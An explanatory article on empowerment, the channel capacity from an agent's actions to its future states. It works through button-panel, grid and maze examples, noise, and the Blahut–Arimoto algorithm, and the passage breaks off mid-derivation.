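# Empowerment: measuring an agent's reachable futures in bits

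## What is empowerment and how is it defined?

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a bacterium, a robot, a person, or a dot on a grid. The measure treats the link between actions and consequences as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the input and a later state of the world as the output. The agent's empowerment is the capacity of that channel in bits. It is zero if nothing the agent does makes a difference, one bit if the agent can reliably choose between two outcomes, and two bits if it can reliably choose among four.

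The measure comes from research on artificial life, and for most of its history it has been used in place of a reward. Engineers give a robot or a simulated creature no task and let it move towards states where its empowerment is high. More recently, it has become a candidate for measuring power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) examines it as one way to track how much control people keep when AI systems act around them.

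### Control without a goal

An adaptive system needs a utility function, a rule that scores situations so that the system can prefer some to others. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) starts from the problem that designers have to write and tune a new one for nearly every task. Animals seem to rely on something more general. Homeostasis, which keeps variables such as body temperature or blood sugar within limits, is part of the explanation, but each species regulates its own set of variables in its own ways.

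A companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment* by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, adds an argument from evolution. Much of the feedback from natural selection comes through death, and populations are small compared with the number of things an animal might try, so this feedback seems too sparse to shape behaviour for each situation. The paper conjectures that some utility function makes up for the missing feedback. The function would have to be local, so that an individual could evaluate it without a long history or a map of the whole world, and universal, so that the same function would work for every species.

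The researchers who introduced empowerment started with things that are plainly worth having, such as sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person. They argued that each matters because it gives its holder more options. Othello players had found something similar in "mobility", the number of moves available to a player, which turned out to be a good guide to who is ahead. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give an everyday example. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, and they can tell this without having a bottle in front of them or imagining the rest of their lives with and without the corkscrew.

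Counting the actions open to an agent doesn't measure its empowerment, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues compare two agents to show this. The first has a hundred different actions that all lead to the same perceived result, so it has no control. The second can reliably force the world into either of two states that it can tell apart, so it has a real choice between two futures, however few actions it has.

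Klyubin and colleagues count two results as different only if they differ in what reaches the agent's own sensors. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same result if only the visible page matters, but different results if the feeling in each hand matters too. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this doesn't increase the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any consequence of it, directly or indirectly.

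### Actions, states and sensor readings

The formal model is a loop that runs in discrete time steps. At each step, the world is in some state, and the agent's sensor gives a reading of it. The agent then picks an action, possibly based on that reading. The state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state.

The founding papers measured an agent's influence on a later sensor reading. Much subsequent work measures influence on the later state itself, which is equivalent when the sensor reports the whole state. Some papers still specify a sensor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a matrix that selects the components of the state the agent seeks to control and leaves the rest out of the calculation. The choice of sensor affects the result because an agent can have plenty of influence over one part of the world and none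 over another.

For example, an agent stands in a hallway in front of a panel with four buttons. Button 1 always sends it to room 1, button 2 to room 2, and so on. Once it arrives, the agent can see which room it is in.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Defining empowerment requires only three quantities from Shannon's theory of communication. Shannon (1948) developed the theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* to study how a message selected at one place can be reproduced at another.

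Entropy is the average uncertainty about a random outcome. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Four equally likely rooms have an entropy of 2 bits, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits.

Mutual information is how much of the uncertainty about one variable goes away, on average, when one learns another:

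$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, works out a case with two symbols. A fair binary input passes through a channel that flips it a quarter of the time. The output has 1 bit of entropy, about 0.81 bits of that remain when the input is known, and the mutual information is therefore about 0.19 bits. A channel that is right three times out of four thus carries less than a fifth of a bit, which is lower than most people would guess.

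Capdepuy describes two worlds in which an agent has no empowerment. In one, every action leads to the same reading, so there is no uncertainty about the outcome. In the other, the reading varies widely but at random, whatever the agent does. This second world would score highly on entropy alone, but knowing the action removes none of the uncertainty, so $H(Y\mid X)$ equals $H(Y)$ and subtracting it leaves zero.

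Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input distribution can produce:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

The maximisation varies only the frequencies of the inputs. The channel, meaning the probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ of each output given each input, stays fixed. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show how much the maximisation can matter, using an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks each action with equal probability, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, because the outcome is nearly always the same (the paper gives about 0.05, in natural-logarithm units). If it instead picks the last action half the time, the mutual information is exactly 1 bit, the correct value for an agent that can choose between two outcomes.

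Jung and colleagues argue that uniform choice isn't a neutral default, because nobody has specified a controller, and that it gives misleading answers whenever many actions duplicate one another. The problem is worse in their second toy world, which has three states and two actions. One state is a trap with no way out. From another, the two actions lead to different places, and the one-step value is 1 bit with either the uniform or the maximising distribution. Over five steps there are 32 action sequences, a large share of which end in the trap. Weighting all 32 equally lowers the mutual information to about 0.19 bits, equivalent to having 1.14 options. The maximising distribution gives no weight to redundant sequences, and the value stays at 1 bit.

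### The n-step definition

Empowerment applies this to the agent's own channel. Let $s$ be the present state, $A_1,\dots,A_n$ the agent's next $n$ actions and $S_n$ the state after the last of them. The $n$-step empowerment of $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n \mid S_0 = s).$$

The input is the whole sequence of actions, treated as a single action with many possible values. With two actions per step and five steps, there are 32 values. The maximum is over joint distributions, so the actions within a sequence may depend on one another. The output is only the state at the end of the horizon $n$. The agent commits to the entire sequence in advance and can't react to what it sees along the way, but closed-loop versions of the measure let it react.

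For the panel, $n = 1$. Suppose the agent presses the four buttons with equal probability. Its next room then has an entropy of 2 bits, and since the button determines the room, none of that uncertainty survives once the button is known:

$$I(A;S_1\mid \text{hallway}) = 2 - 0 = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

Other distributions give less than 2 bits. For example, probabilities of one half, one quarter, one eighth and one eighth give 1.75 bits. No distribution over four buttons can give more than 2 bits, because a choice among four options has at most 2 bits of entropy, and the outcome cannot contain more information about the choice than that. So the panel's empowerment is 2 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of rooms the agent can reach. Empowerment always equals the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes when nothing is random. Raising 2 to the power of the empowerment gives the effective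 number of futures, which is four here.

The early papers mostly left out the condition $S_0 = s$. Without it, one can still compute a single "context-free" value that lumps all starting states together. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, separate the two versions and point out that the state-specific value, averaged over starting states, is always at least as large as the context-free one. For example, if a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, an agent that can either leave it or toggle it can produce light or darkness from either starting state, which is 1 bit. If the two starting states are lumped together, each action leads to light half the time, so the action carries no information about the result and the value is 0. The value is also 0 for an agent that cannot see the lamp. The state-specific version assigns a number to each state, so an agent can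 compare places and prefer the hallway with the panel to a hallway without one.

### The maximising distribution as a scoring device

Readers often mistake the maximising distribution for the behaviour of an agent that seeks empowerment, because a distribution over actions looks like a policy, a rule for choosing what to do. The founding papers encourage this reading. Klyubin and colleagues correctly describe the maximising distributions as those an agent should follow to get the most information into its sensor, but an agent seldom has any reason to want that.

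An empowerment-seeking agent computes the empowerment of each state it could move to next and goes where the value is highest. In front of the panel, the maximising distribution assigns equal probability to all four buttons, but the agent would walk up to the panel and then press nothing if the four rooms were dead ends. Jung and colleagues compare this to a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal for a penalty kick because either side can be reached from there, even though the goalkeeper will dive to only one.

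Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say explicitly that the maximising distribution is "a device for scoring the state" and does not predict what the person at the controls will do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* aptly calls it the "probing policy". In the example with 100 actions, there isn't even a single maximising distribution. Half the probability must go to the odd action, but the other half can be split among the remaining 99 in any proportions. All of these distributions give 1 bit, so it would be strange to read any of them as a forecast.

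### Actions set by intervention

Mutual information is symmetric, so the button carries as much information about the room as the room does about the button. The formula for $I(X;Y)$ doesn't show whether either caused the other. Klyubin and colleagues stress that capacity is different, because the maximum makes sense only if someone has complete control over the input.

Merely observing an agent can give the wrong value for its empowerment. Suppose the panel's buttons do nothing. A timer sends the agent to a random room and, just beforehand, lights the button for that room. The agent habitually presses whichever button is lit. An observer who logs buttons and rooms will find a perfect match, with 2 bits of mutual information between them, even though the agent has no influence over where it goes. The observer can discover this by having the agent ignore the lights and choose its button by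 rolling a die, which makes the match disappear.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, give a minimal example of the same structure, in which one random bit feeds two variables that each copy it. The mutual information between the copies is 1 bit, but the causal flow from one to the other is 0. They compare testing for causal flow to tracing a river with a dye that does not occur there naturally. Wherever the dye turns up downstream, water must have flowed. For an agent, the dye is a source of randomness independent of everything else in the world. Klyubin and colleagues cut the link from sensors to actions, let this source choose the actions, and measure how much of its randomness reappears at the sensor. They liken this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

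Observation alone is sometimes enough to determine the causal channel. Klyubin and colleagues identify one such setting, in which an observer can log the complete state of the system at each step, including the timer's hidden choice, so the false correlation disappears. This is usually possible in simulations. In general, though, different mechanisms can produce the same records. Ay and Polani extend their example with a third variable that depends on the two copies. Under one mechanism, it always takes the value of the first copy. Under another, it does so only when the two copies agree, and is otherwise set by a coin toss. Without intervention, the two copies always agree, so both mechanisms produce exactly the same records. If an experimenter holds the second copy fixed and sets the first by a fair coin toss, however, the information flow from the first copy to the third variable is 1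 bit under the first mechanism and about 0.31 bits under the second.

### Potential and effective empowerment

Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it depends on what the agent could do from a state, not on what it actually does. Capdepuy distinguishes potential information flow from the actual flow that an agent's controller produces. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call the two quantities potential empowerment, which is the capacity, and effective empowerment, which is the mutual information that one particular policy achieves.

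At the panel the two come apart easily:

| How the agent presses | Effective empowerment | Potential empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| always button 1 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| button 1 or 2, by a fair coin | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| all four with equal probability | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The effective value cannot exceed the potential value, because the potential value is the maximum over a set of candidate policies that includes the actual one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop version of this inequality to put an upper limit on how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from their behaviour.

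The effective value in the first row is 0 even though the agent that always presses button 1 causes its own arrival in room 1. Without the press, it would still be in the hallway. Mutual information measures only variation that the output shares with the input, and this agent's input never varies. A low effective value can therefore come from either a steady habit or a broken panel. The potential value distinguishes the two cases, because it would also be 0 for a panel with dead buttons.

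Capdepuy notes that empowerment sets aside the agent's controller but keeps the constraints under which any controller would have to work, such as the body and the information within its reach. An agent that computes its own empowerment also has to rely on its model of the world, and Salge and colleagues call the result an approximation. A poor model will skew it. For example, an agent that wrongly believes all four buttons lead to room 1 will calculate its empowerment as zero when it is actually 2 bits. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, build this dependence into the definition by using a channel from actions to the observations the agent anticipates.

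The two quantities lead to opposite behaviour. Ji and colleagues picture a hiker on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb, with trails running down on every side. A policy that seeks high potential empowerment climbs to the summit and stays there, because it offers the most trails. A policy that maximises effective empowerment sets off from wherever it starts and takes a different trail on each outing, so that where it ends up reveals which trail it chose. The phrase "empowerment maximisation" fits both. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the capacity of a state is already a maximum, so it cannot itself be optimised. Training can instead bring a policy's information closer to that capacity, or steer the agent towards states where the capacity is high.

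Much of the large-scale work in machine learning does the first of these. In mutual information skill learning, a policy receives a random code at the start of each run, and training rewards it when an observer could recover the code from the states it later visits. Ji and colleagues observe that some of these methods are called empowerment although they optimise only the effective kind. The methods also generally assume a fixed starting state, so a robot trained this way can become very good at using the options it has there without ever looking for a state with more.

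## Why is it the logarithm of a count when nothing is random?

The value of 2 bits for the four-button panel is one case of a rule that covers every agent whose actions have certain results. Let $R_n(s)$ be the set of states the agent could be in $n$ steps after leaving $s$, and let $|R_n(s)|$, the reachability count, be the number of states in that set. Then

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \log_2 |R_n(s)|.$$

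### The proof

When results are certain, each action sequence leads from $s$ to exactly one final state. Anyone who knows the sequence therefore knows the final state, and the conditional entropy $H(S_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_n,S_0=s)$ is zero. The mutual information is therefore just the entropy of the final state:

$$I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid S_0=s) = H(S_n\mid S_0=s).$$

Finding the capacity now means finding the distribution over action sequences that makes the final state as uncertain as possible.

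That uncertainty has a limit. Suppose the agent can reach $k$ states and ends in state $i$ with probability $p_i$. Leaving out any states with probability zero,

$$H(S_n\mid S_0=s) - \log_2 k = \sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{1}{k\,p_i} \;\le\; \log_2\sum_i p_i\,\frac{1}{k\,p_i} \;\le\; \log_2 1 = 0.$$

The step from the sum of logarithms to the logarithm of a sum uses Jensen's inequality. The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The sum inside the logarithm has at most $k$ terms, each equal to $1/k$, so it cannot exceed 1. The entropy is therefore at most $\log_2 k$, and it equals $\log_2 k$ only when all $k$ states are equally likely.

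The agent chooses actions, not states, so we still need to show that it can make the reachable states equally likely. Salge and colleagues assume this in their version of the proof, and Ji and colleagues show it explicitly. For each of the $k$ reachable states, the agent picks one action sequence that leads there. It gives each of these $k$ sequences probability $1/k$ and every other sequence probability zero. The final state is then equally likely to be any of the $k$, so its entropy is exactly $\log_2 k$, which is the upper limit.

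The formula also needs a known starting state, as the lamp example showed. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, gives a stricter condition for worlds where all apparent randomness comes from facts the agent doesn't know, such as the exact initial conditions. The formula holds if one fixes all of these facts, but if one fixes only the physical state, the others can act as noise and empowerment may no longer be the logarithm of a count.

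If every action sequence leads to the same state, the count is 1 and the empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$. Klyubin and colleagues suggest representing death this way. Once a predator has eaten the agent, all the agent's actions have the same effect, so its empowerment drops to zero.

### Which states to count

Klyubin and colleagues use an agent on an infinite square grid to show how much the count depends on the sensor. At each step, it can move to one of the four adjacent cells or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. After one step it can be in any of 5 cells. Each further step adds a ring of cells around these, with 8 in the second ring, 12 in the third and so on, so the count after $n$ steps is

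$$1 + 4(1+2+\dots+n) = 2n^2+2n+1.$$

For five steps this gives 61 cells, or 5.93 bits, wherever the agent starts.

They then add a box that the agent can push, and let the sensor report the box's position too. The agent can still reach the same 61 cells, but two routes to the same cell may now leave the box in different places, and these count as different results. The five-step value rises as the agent gets closer to the box, up to 7.79 bits, or about 220 combinations of the two positions. If the sensor leaves out the box, the value goes back to 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can still push the box.

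A box that won't move blocks the agent and lowers empowerment nearby, to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable cells. Whether the sensor reports the box's position makes no difference here, because that position never changes and so carries no information about what the agent did.

The option to stay put raises the agent's empowerment. The formula counts the states the agent can be in after exactly $n$ steps, and because the agent can stay put, these are the same as the states it can reach in $n$ steps or fewer. If it had to move every time, it would alternate between black and white cells, as if the grid were coloured like a chessboard. After five steps it could be in only 36 cells, and its empowerment would be 5.17 bits.

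### Duplicate action sequences

On the open grid, an agent that takes two steps has 25 possible action sequences but can end up in only 13 cells. Five sequences bring it back to where it started: staying put twice, or stepping out in any of the four directions and coming back. Eight other cells can each be reached by two sequences, and the remaining four, two steps away in a straight line, by only one.

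If the agent picks all 25 sequences with equal probability, it ends up back at its starting point a fifth of the time. The mutual information is then 3.54 bits, equivalent to about 11.6 equally likely cells. The maximising distribution corrects for the duplicates by making all 13 cells equally likely, which gives $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating all the sequences with the same result as a single "meta-action". This works because the probability of ending in a cell is the sum of the probabilities of the sequences that lead there, and how that probability is divided among them doesn't affect the final state. A 26th sequence would therefore add to the agent's empowerment only if it led to a cell other than the 13 it can already reach.

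This makes the value easy to compute when nothing is random. A program can start with the set containing only $s$, replace it with the set of all states one action away from its members, repeat this $n$ times and count the states in the final set. It doesn't need to search over probability distributions or list the action sequences, whose number grows exponentially with the horizon. The set can never contain more states than the world does.

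Salge and colleagues describe a related shortcut by Anthony and colleagues, "impoverished empowerment", which builds long action sequences in stages. Each stage keeps only a limited number of sequences, chosen so that together they give the agent the highest empowerment, and then extends them. When nothing is random, it never keeps two sequences with the same end state.

Salge and colleagues notice a drawback of the measure in the deterministic case. Any two states that the agent can tell apart count as two, no matter how different they are. Two action sequences that end in neighbouring cells therefore count as much as two that end at opposite sides of the world.

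### Two ceilings

Each action sequence leads to one state, so the agent cannot reach more states than it has sequences. It also cannot reach more states than there are. If it has $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions at each step and the world has $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, taking logarithms gives two ceilings:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s)\le n\log_2|\mathcal{A}| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{E}_n(s)\le \log_2|\mathcal{S}|.$$

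Both hold even when outcomes are random, because mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable.

An agent reaches the action ceiling when no two action sequences have the same result. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent whose sensor records every action it has ever taken. Each sequence then gives a different reading, so the agent has $n\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$ bits of empowerment whether it is in an open field or a walled cell. An agent reaches the state ceiling when the horizon is long enough for it to reach every state from any starting state.

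In either case, the value is the same at every state, so an agent seeking high empowerment has no reason to prefer one state to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who needed avatars with limited knowledge and power to take any meaningful part in the Trojan War. A designer who wants empowerment to guide behaviour therefore has to choose a horizon and sensor that keep the agent well below both ceilings. Salge and colleagues leave open how to make that choice.

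### Five steps in a maze

Klyubin and colleagues also computed empowerment in a maze of 10 by 10 cells. The agent has the same five actions, but walls separate some of the cells, and if the agent tries to walk through one, it stays where it is. Its sensor gives its position.

Over five steps the agent has $5^5 = 3{,}125$ action sequences, so the action ceiling is $\log_2 3{,}125 = 11.61$ bits. The state ceiling is lower, at $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. Actual empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined cell to 5.52 bits in the best-connected one.

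Raising 2 to these values gives the number of cells the agent can reach, which is 11 from the worst position and 46 from the best. On average, 284 action sequences lead to each reachable cell from the worst position, and 68 from the best. An agent that judged its position by the number of action sequences available would count 3,125 everywhere and could not distinguish a dead end from a junction.

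Csaky uses this relation between bits and the effective number of futures to work out how much capacity a controller needs. A controller with $C$ bits can bring about only $2^C$ different final values. By this standard, an agent in the maze's best cell is 1.12 bits short of being able to choose freely among all 100 cells within five steps, and an agent in the worst cell is 3.18 bits short.

### Why bits and not a count

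When an agent has several independent choices, the number of outcomes it can reach is the product of the numbers for each choice. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the empowerment from each choice can be added.

Suppose an agent controls a dial with ten positions. It can produce ten settings, so its empowerment is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. If it gets a second dial, it can combine any position of one with any position of the other, for 100 settings in all. The counts multiply, but the bits add: $3.32 + 3.32 = 6.64$. In general, if an agent can reach $k_1$ states of one system and $k_2$ states of another, in any combination, then

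$$\log_2(k_1k_2) = \log_2 k_1 + \log_2 k_2.$$

The agent gets the full sum only if it can set the two dials in any combination. Suppose it has time to turn only one of them. It can put the first dial in any of ten positions and leave the second alone, or the other way round, and the two sets overlap in the setting where it touches neither. That makes 19 settings, or 4.25 bits, far less than the 6.64 bits it would have if it could turn both.

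The convention is older than Shannon's theory. Hartley (1928), in *Transmission of Information*, wanted to compare telegraph, telephone and television systems, and began with an operator whose key has three positions. Two selections can produce 9 sequences, and $n$ selections can produce $3^n$. With $s$ symbols there are $s^n$ sequences, where $s$ is the number of symbols and not a state. Hartley assumed that there was no outside interference, so his theory covered the case where nothing is random.

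Hartley first considered measuring information by the number of possible sequences, but decided that this was "not suitable". With a three-position key, the first selection would raise the total from 1 to 3, the second from 3 to 9 and the third from 9 to 27, so each selection would contribute more than the last. But the equipment works the same way for every selection, and a telegraph system can send a second ten-word message as easily as the first.

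Hartley set two rules. The amount of information had to be proportional to the number of selections, $n$, so it equals $Kn$ for some constant $K$ that depends on the number of symbols, $s$. And two systems that could produce equally many sequences had to have the same amount of information. For example, four selections from two symbols give 16 sequences, and so do two selections from four symbols. If $s_1^{n_1} = s_2^{n_2}$, then $n_1\log s_1 = n_2\log s_2$, so $K_1n_1 = K_2n_2$ can hold in all such cases only if $K$ is proportional to $\log s$. The information is therefore $n\log s$, or $\log s^n$, which is the logarithm of the number of possible sequences. *Information*, an explainer in the online mathematics magazine *Plus*, also says that only a logarithmic function satisfies both rules.

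One advantage of the logarithm is that the answer doesn't depend on how one groups the selections. In the Baudot telegraph system, each character consists of five symbols with two possible values each, so there are 32 characters. A character carries 5 bits whether one counts it as five choices between two symbols or as one choice among 32. Likewise, treating an agent's five moves in a maze as one action with 3,125 possible values doesn't change the ceiling or the empowerment.

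Shannon adopted the logarithm twenty years later because it was convenient. He wrote that if all the messages in a finite set are equally likely, their number or any function that always rises with it could serve as the measure. But quantities that matter to engineers tend to grow linearly with the logarithm. For example, adding one relay, a switch with two positions, doubles the number of states and adds 1 bit. The logarithm also fits the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much as one, and it simplifies the mathematics. The base only sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, a word that Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey.

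### What one more option is worth

Because bits add across independent choices, going from $k$ reachable states to $k+1$ adds $\log_2\frac{k+1}{k}$ bits, an amount that shrinks as $k$ grows.

| Reachable states | Empowerment (bits) | Gain from one more state (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.585 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.322 |
| 11 | 3.46 | 0.126 |
| 46 | 5.52 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.014 |

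The third reachable state adds 0.585 bits and the 101st adds 0.014. To gain a full bit, the agent has to double the number of states it can reach, whether from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100. In the maze, removing a wall to make one more cell reachable would add about four times as much empowerment in the worst position as in the best.

The derivation doesn't imply that the first few options matter most to an agent, even though each new option adds fewer bits than the last, as with diminishing returns. Hartley's rules cover symbols and selections, not their value. He mentions that a single "yes" or "no" at the end of a long discussion can have extraordinary significance, but sets this aside as a matter of psychology. Similarly, the 101st exit from a building would add 0.014 bits even if it were the only one that wasn't on fire.

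### Whether the logarithm changes anything

For a single agent whose actions have deterministic outcomes, the logarithm changes very little. It rises whenever the count rises, so both rank states in the same order. An agent in the maze that steps to the adjacent cell with the highest empowerment would take the same step if it compared counts. The two scales also hold the same information, since raising 2 to the empowerment gives back the count. An agent with two ten-position dials has ten times as many settings as an agent with one, and twice the empowerment.

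The scale starts to matter when someone compares gains. Suppose a designer can increase an agent's reachable states either from 2 to 4 or from 40 to 60. The first change adds 2 states and the second adds 20, but the first adds more bits, 1 compared with 0.585. To judge which change does more for the agent, the designer has to choose a scale, and the theorem doesn't determine which one to use.

The logarithm also matters when values are added up over time. Ji and colleagues define a policy that maximises the discounted sum of empowerment over the states it passes through. Ignoring the discounting, suppose such a policy can choose between two routes, each of which passes through two states. On the first route, the agent can reach 2 states from the first stop and 20 from the second, while on the second route it can reach 8 from each. Adding counts favours the first route by 22 to 16, but adding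 bits favours the second by 6 to 5.32. The logarithm reverses the choice even though nothing is random and there is only one agent. It can do the same when one averages values over a lottery or adds them up across several agents.

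## How does noise change the value?

When chance plays a part, the same actions can lead to different states on different occasions, and capacity subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Writing $a$ for a whole action sequence,

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a)}\Big[H(S_n\mid S_0=s)-\sum_a p(a)\,H(S_n\mid a,\,S_0=s)\Big].$$

The final state has high entropy when the agent's choices and the noise together spread it over many possibilities. The empowerment calculation subtracts the part of that entropy due to noise.

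Noise here means anything that affects the outcome without being fixed by the agent's actions, such as a slippery floor or another agent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate the empowerment of a person who acts alongside a robot by averaging over the robot's possible actions, so any randomness in the robot's behaviour becomes noise in the person's channel.

### Four unreliable buttons

Suppose each button on the panel now leads to its intended room with probability 0.7 and to each of the other three rooms with probability 0.1. After any press, the remaining uncertainty about the room is

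$$-0.7\log_2 0.7-3\times 0.1\log_2 0.1=1.357\text{ bits}.$$

Whichever button the agent presses, 1.357 bits of uncertainty about the room remain, so the agent can't reduce this amount by favouring some buttons. Empowerment is therefore highest when the room is as unpredictable as possible to someone who doesn't know the button. Pressing all four buttons equally often achieves this, making that uncertainty 2 bits. The panel's empowerment is $2-1.357=0.643$ bits, and the effective number of futures is $2^{0.643}=1.56$. The agent can still reach all four rooms, so the logarithm of the reachability count remains 2 bits.

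The buttons' reliability differs from row to row in the table, but misses are always split equally among the other three rooms. The reachability count is 4 in every row.

| Chance of the intended room | Uncertainty left after a press (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | Effective number of futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.097 | 1.903 | 3.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.627 | 1.373 | 2.59 |
| 0.7 | 1.357 | 0.643 | 1.56 |
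| 0.5 | 1.792 | 0.208 | 1.15 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.585 | 0.415 | 1.33 |

Small amounts of noise reduce empowerment sharply. If one press in ten leads to the wrong room, the agent loses almost a third of its bits. When the probability of reaching the intended room is 0.25, the choice of button has no effect on where the agent ends up, and empowerment is zero. Empowerment rises again at the bottom of the table, where a button never leads to its intended room. Each press then reliably rules out one room, which still gives the agent some control because capacity doesn't depend on how the buttons are labelled.

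Much of the loss comes from not knowing which presses failed. The 0.7 panel behaves like one that works perfectly 60% of the time and otherwise fails by picking a room at random, since a random pick hits the intended room a quarter of the time. Suppose a light comes on after each failure and counts as part of the state. The agent can't influence the light, and the agent reaches each room as often as before. But 60% of presses now carry 2 bits and the rest carry none, so empowerment is 1.2 bits, nearly twice what it was without the light.

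Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random noisy panels, each with eight actions and five outcomes. They drew the outcome probabilities for each action so that all possible distributions were equally likely. Every outcome was reachable on every panel, so the capacity would be $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits if the agent could choose among them reliably. The average capacity was 0.585 bits, about a quarter of that.

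The effect also appears in a small simulation in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), where an agent moves around a ring and sometimes slips. A higher skill setting reduces the slipping. Median two-step empowerment rose from 0.73 bits at the lowest setting to 1.00 at the middle one and 1.34 at the highest.

### When one button is noisier than another

On the four-button panel, pressing each button equally often is best because the noise affects every button the same way. Noise can also affect buttons differently. On a two-button panel, for example, button A might always lead to room 1, while button B leads to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability.

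Let $q$ be the probability of pressing B. The agent ends up in room 2 with probability $q/2$. Pressing A leaves no uncertainty about the room and pressing B leaves 1 bit, so the average is $q$ bits. The mutual information is

$$I(q)=h(q/2)-q,$$

where $h(x)$ is the entropy of a variable with two outcomes, one of which has probability $x$. If the agent only ever presses A, the result is $0-0=0$. If it only ever presses B, the result is $1-1=0$. Between these extremes, setting the derivative to zero gives

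$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1-q/2}{q/2}=1,$$

so at the maximum the agent must be four times as likely to end up in room 1 as in room 2. This makes $q/2$ equal to 0.2 and $q$ equal to 0.4. The best distribution presses B two times in five, and the capacity is $0.722-0.4=0.322$ bits, or exactly $\log_2\frac54$. The effective number of futures is 1.25, although the agent can reach two rooms.

B gets less than half the presses because it is the only source of noise, but it still gets some because it is the only way to reach room 2. Pressing the buttons equally often would give 0.311 bits. The difference is small here, but it shows that choosing actions uniformly can give less than the maximum even when no two actions duplicate each other.

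### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Few noisy channels have a formula as simple as this one. The standard method for the rest is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It starts with a guess at the best distribution over actions and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose outcomes differ most from the average.

To measure how much an action stands out, the algorithm uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

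$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is the average strength of the evidence, in bits, that an outcome drawn from $P$ gives for $P$ over $Q$. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. Pressing A always takes the agent to room 1, which is twice as likely under A as under B, so the divergence from A to B is 1 bit. The divergence from B to A is infinite, because B sometimes leads to room 2 and A never does.

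Each step of the algorithm has three parts:

1. Average the outcome distributions of all the actions, weighted by their current probabilities, to get $\bar p(s')=\sum_a p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)$.
2. For each action, compute the divergence $D_a$ from its own outcome distribution to this average.
3. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{D_a}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

For the two-button panel, start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. The average outcome is room 1 with probability 0.75 and room 2 with probability 0.25. The divergences are

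$$D_A=\log_2\frac{1}{0.75}=0.415,\qquad D_B=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.75}+\tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.25}=0.208.$$

Multiplying gives $0.5\times2^{0.415}=0.667$ for A and $0.5\times2^{0.208}=0.577$ for B. Dividing both by their sum, 1.244, gives new probabilities of 0.536 and 0.464. Mutual information, the average of the divergences weighted by the action probabilities, rises from 0.311 to 0.317 bits. A second step gives 0.559 and 0.441. After ten steps the probability of A is about 0.599, close to the exact answer of 0.6.

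Salge and colleagues write the update with $e^{D_a}$, which is equivalent only if the divergences use natural logarithms. They also warn against starting any action at probability zero, because the update multiplies each probability and so leaves a zero unchanged. If the two-button calculation started with all the probability on B, it would stay there and give a capacity of zero.

To see why the algorithm converges, imagine an observer who sees which room the agent enters and has a table of guesses, $\varphi(a\mid s')$, for the probability that it pressed each button. Score the table and the action probabilities together by

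$$\sum_{a,s'}p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)\log_2\frac{\varphi(a\mid s')}{p(a)}.$$

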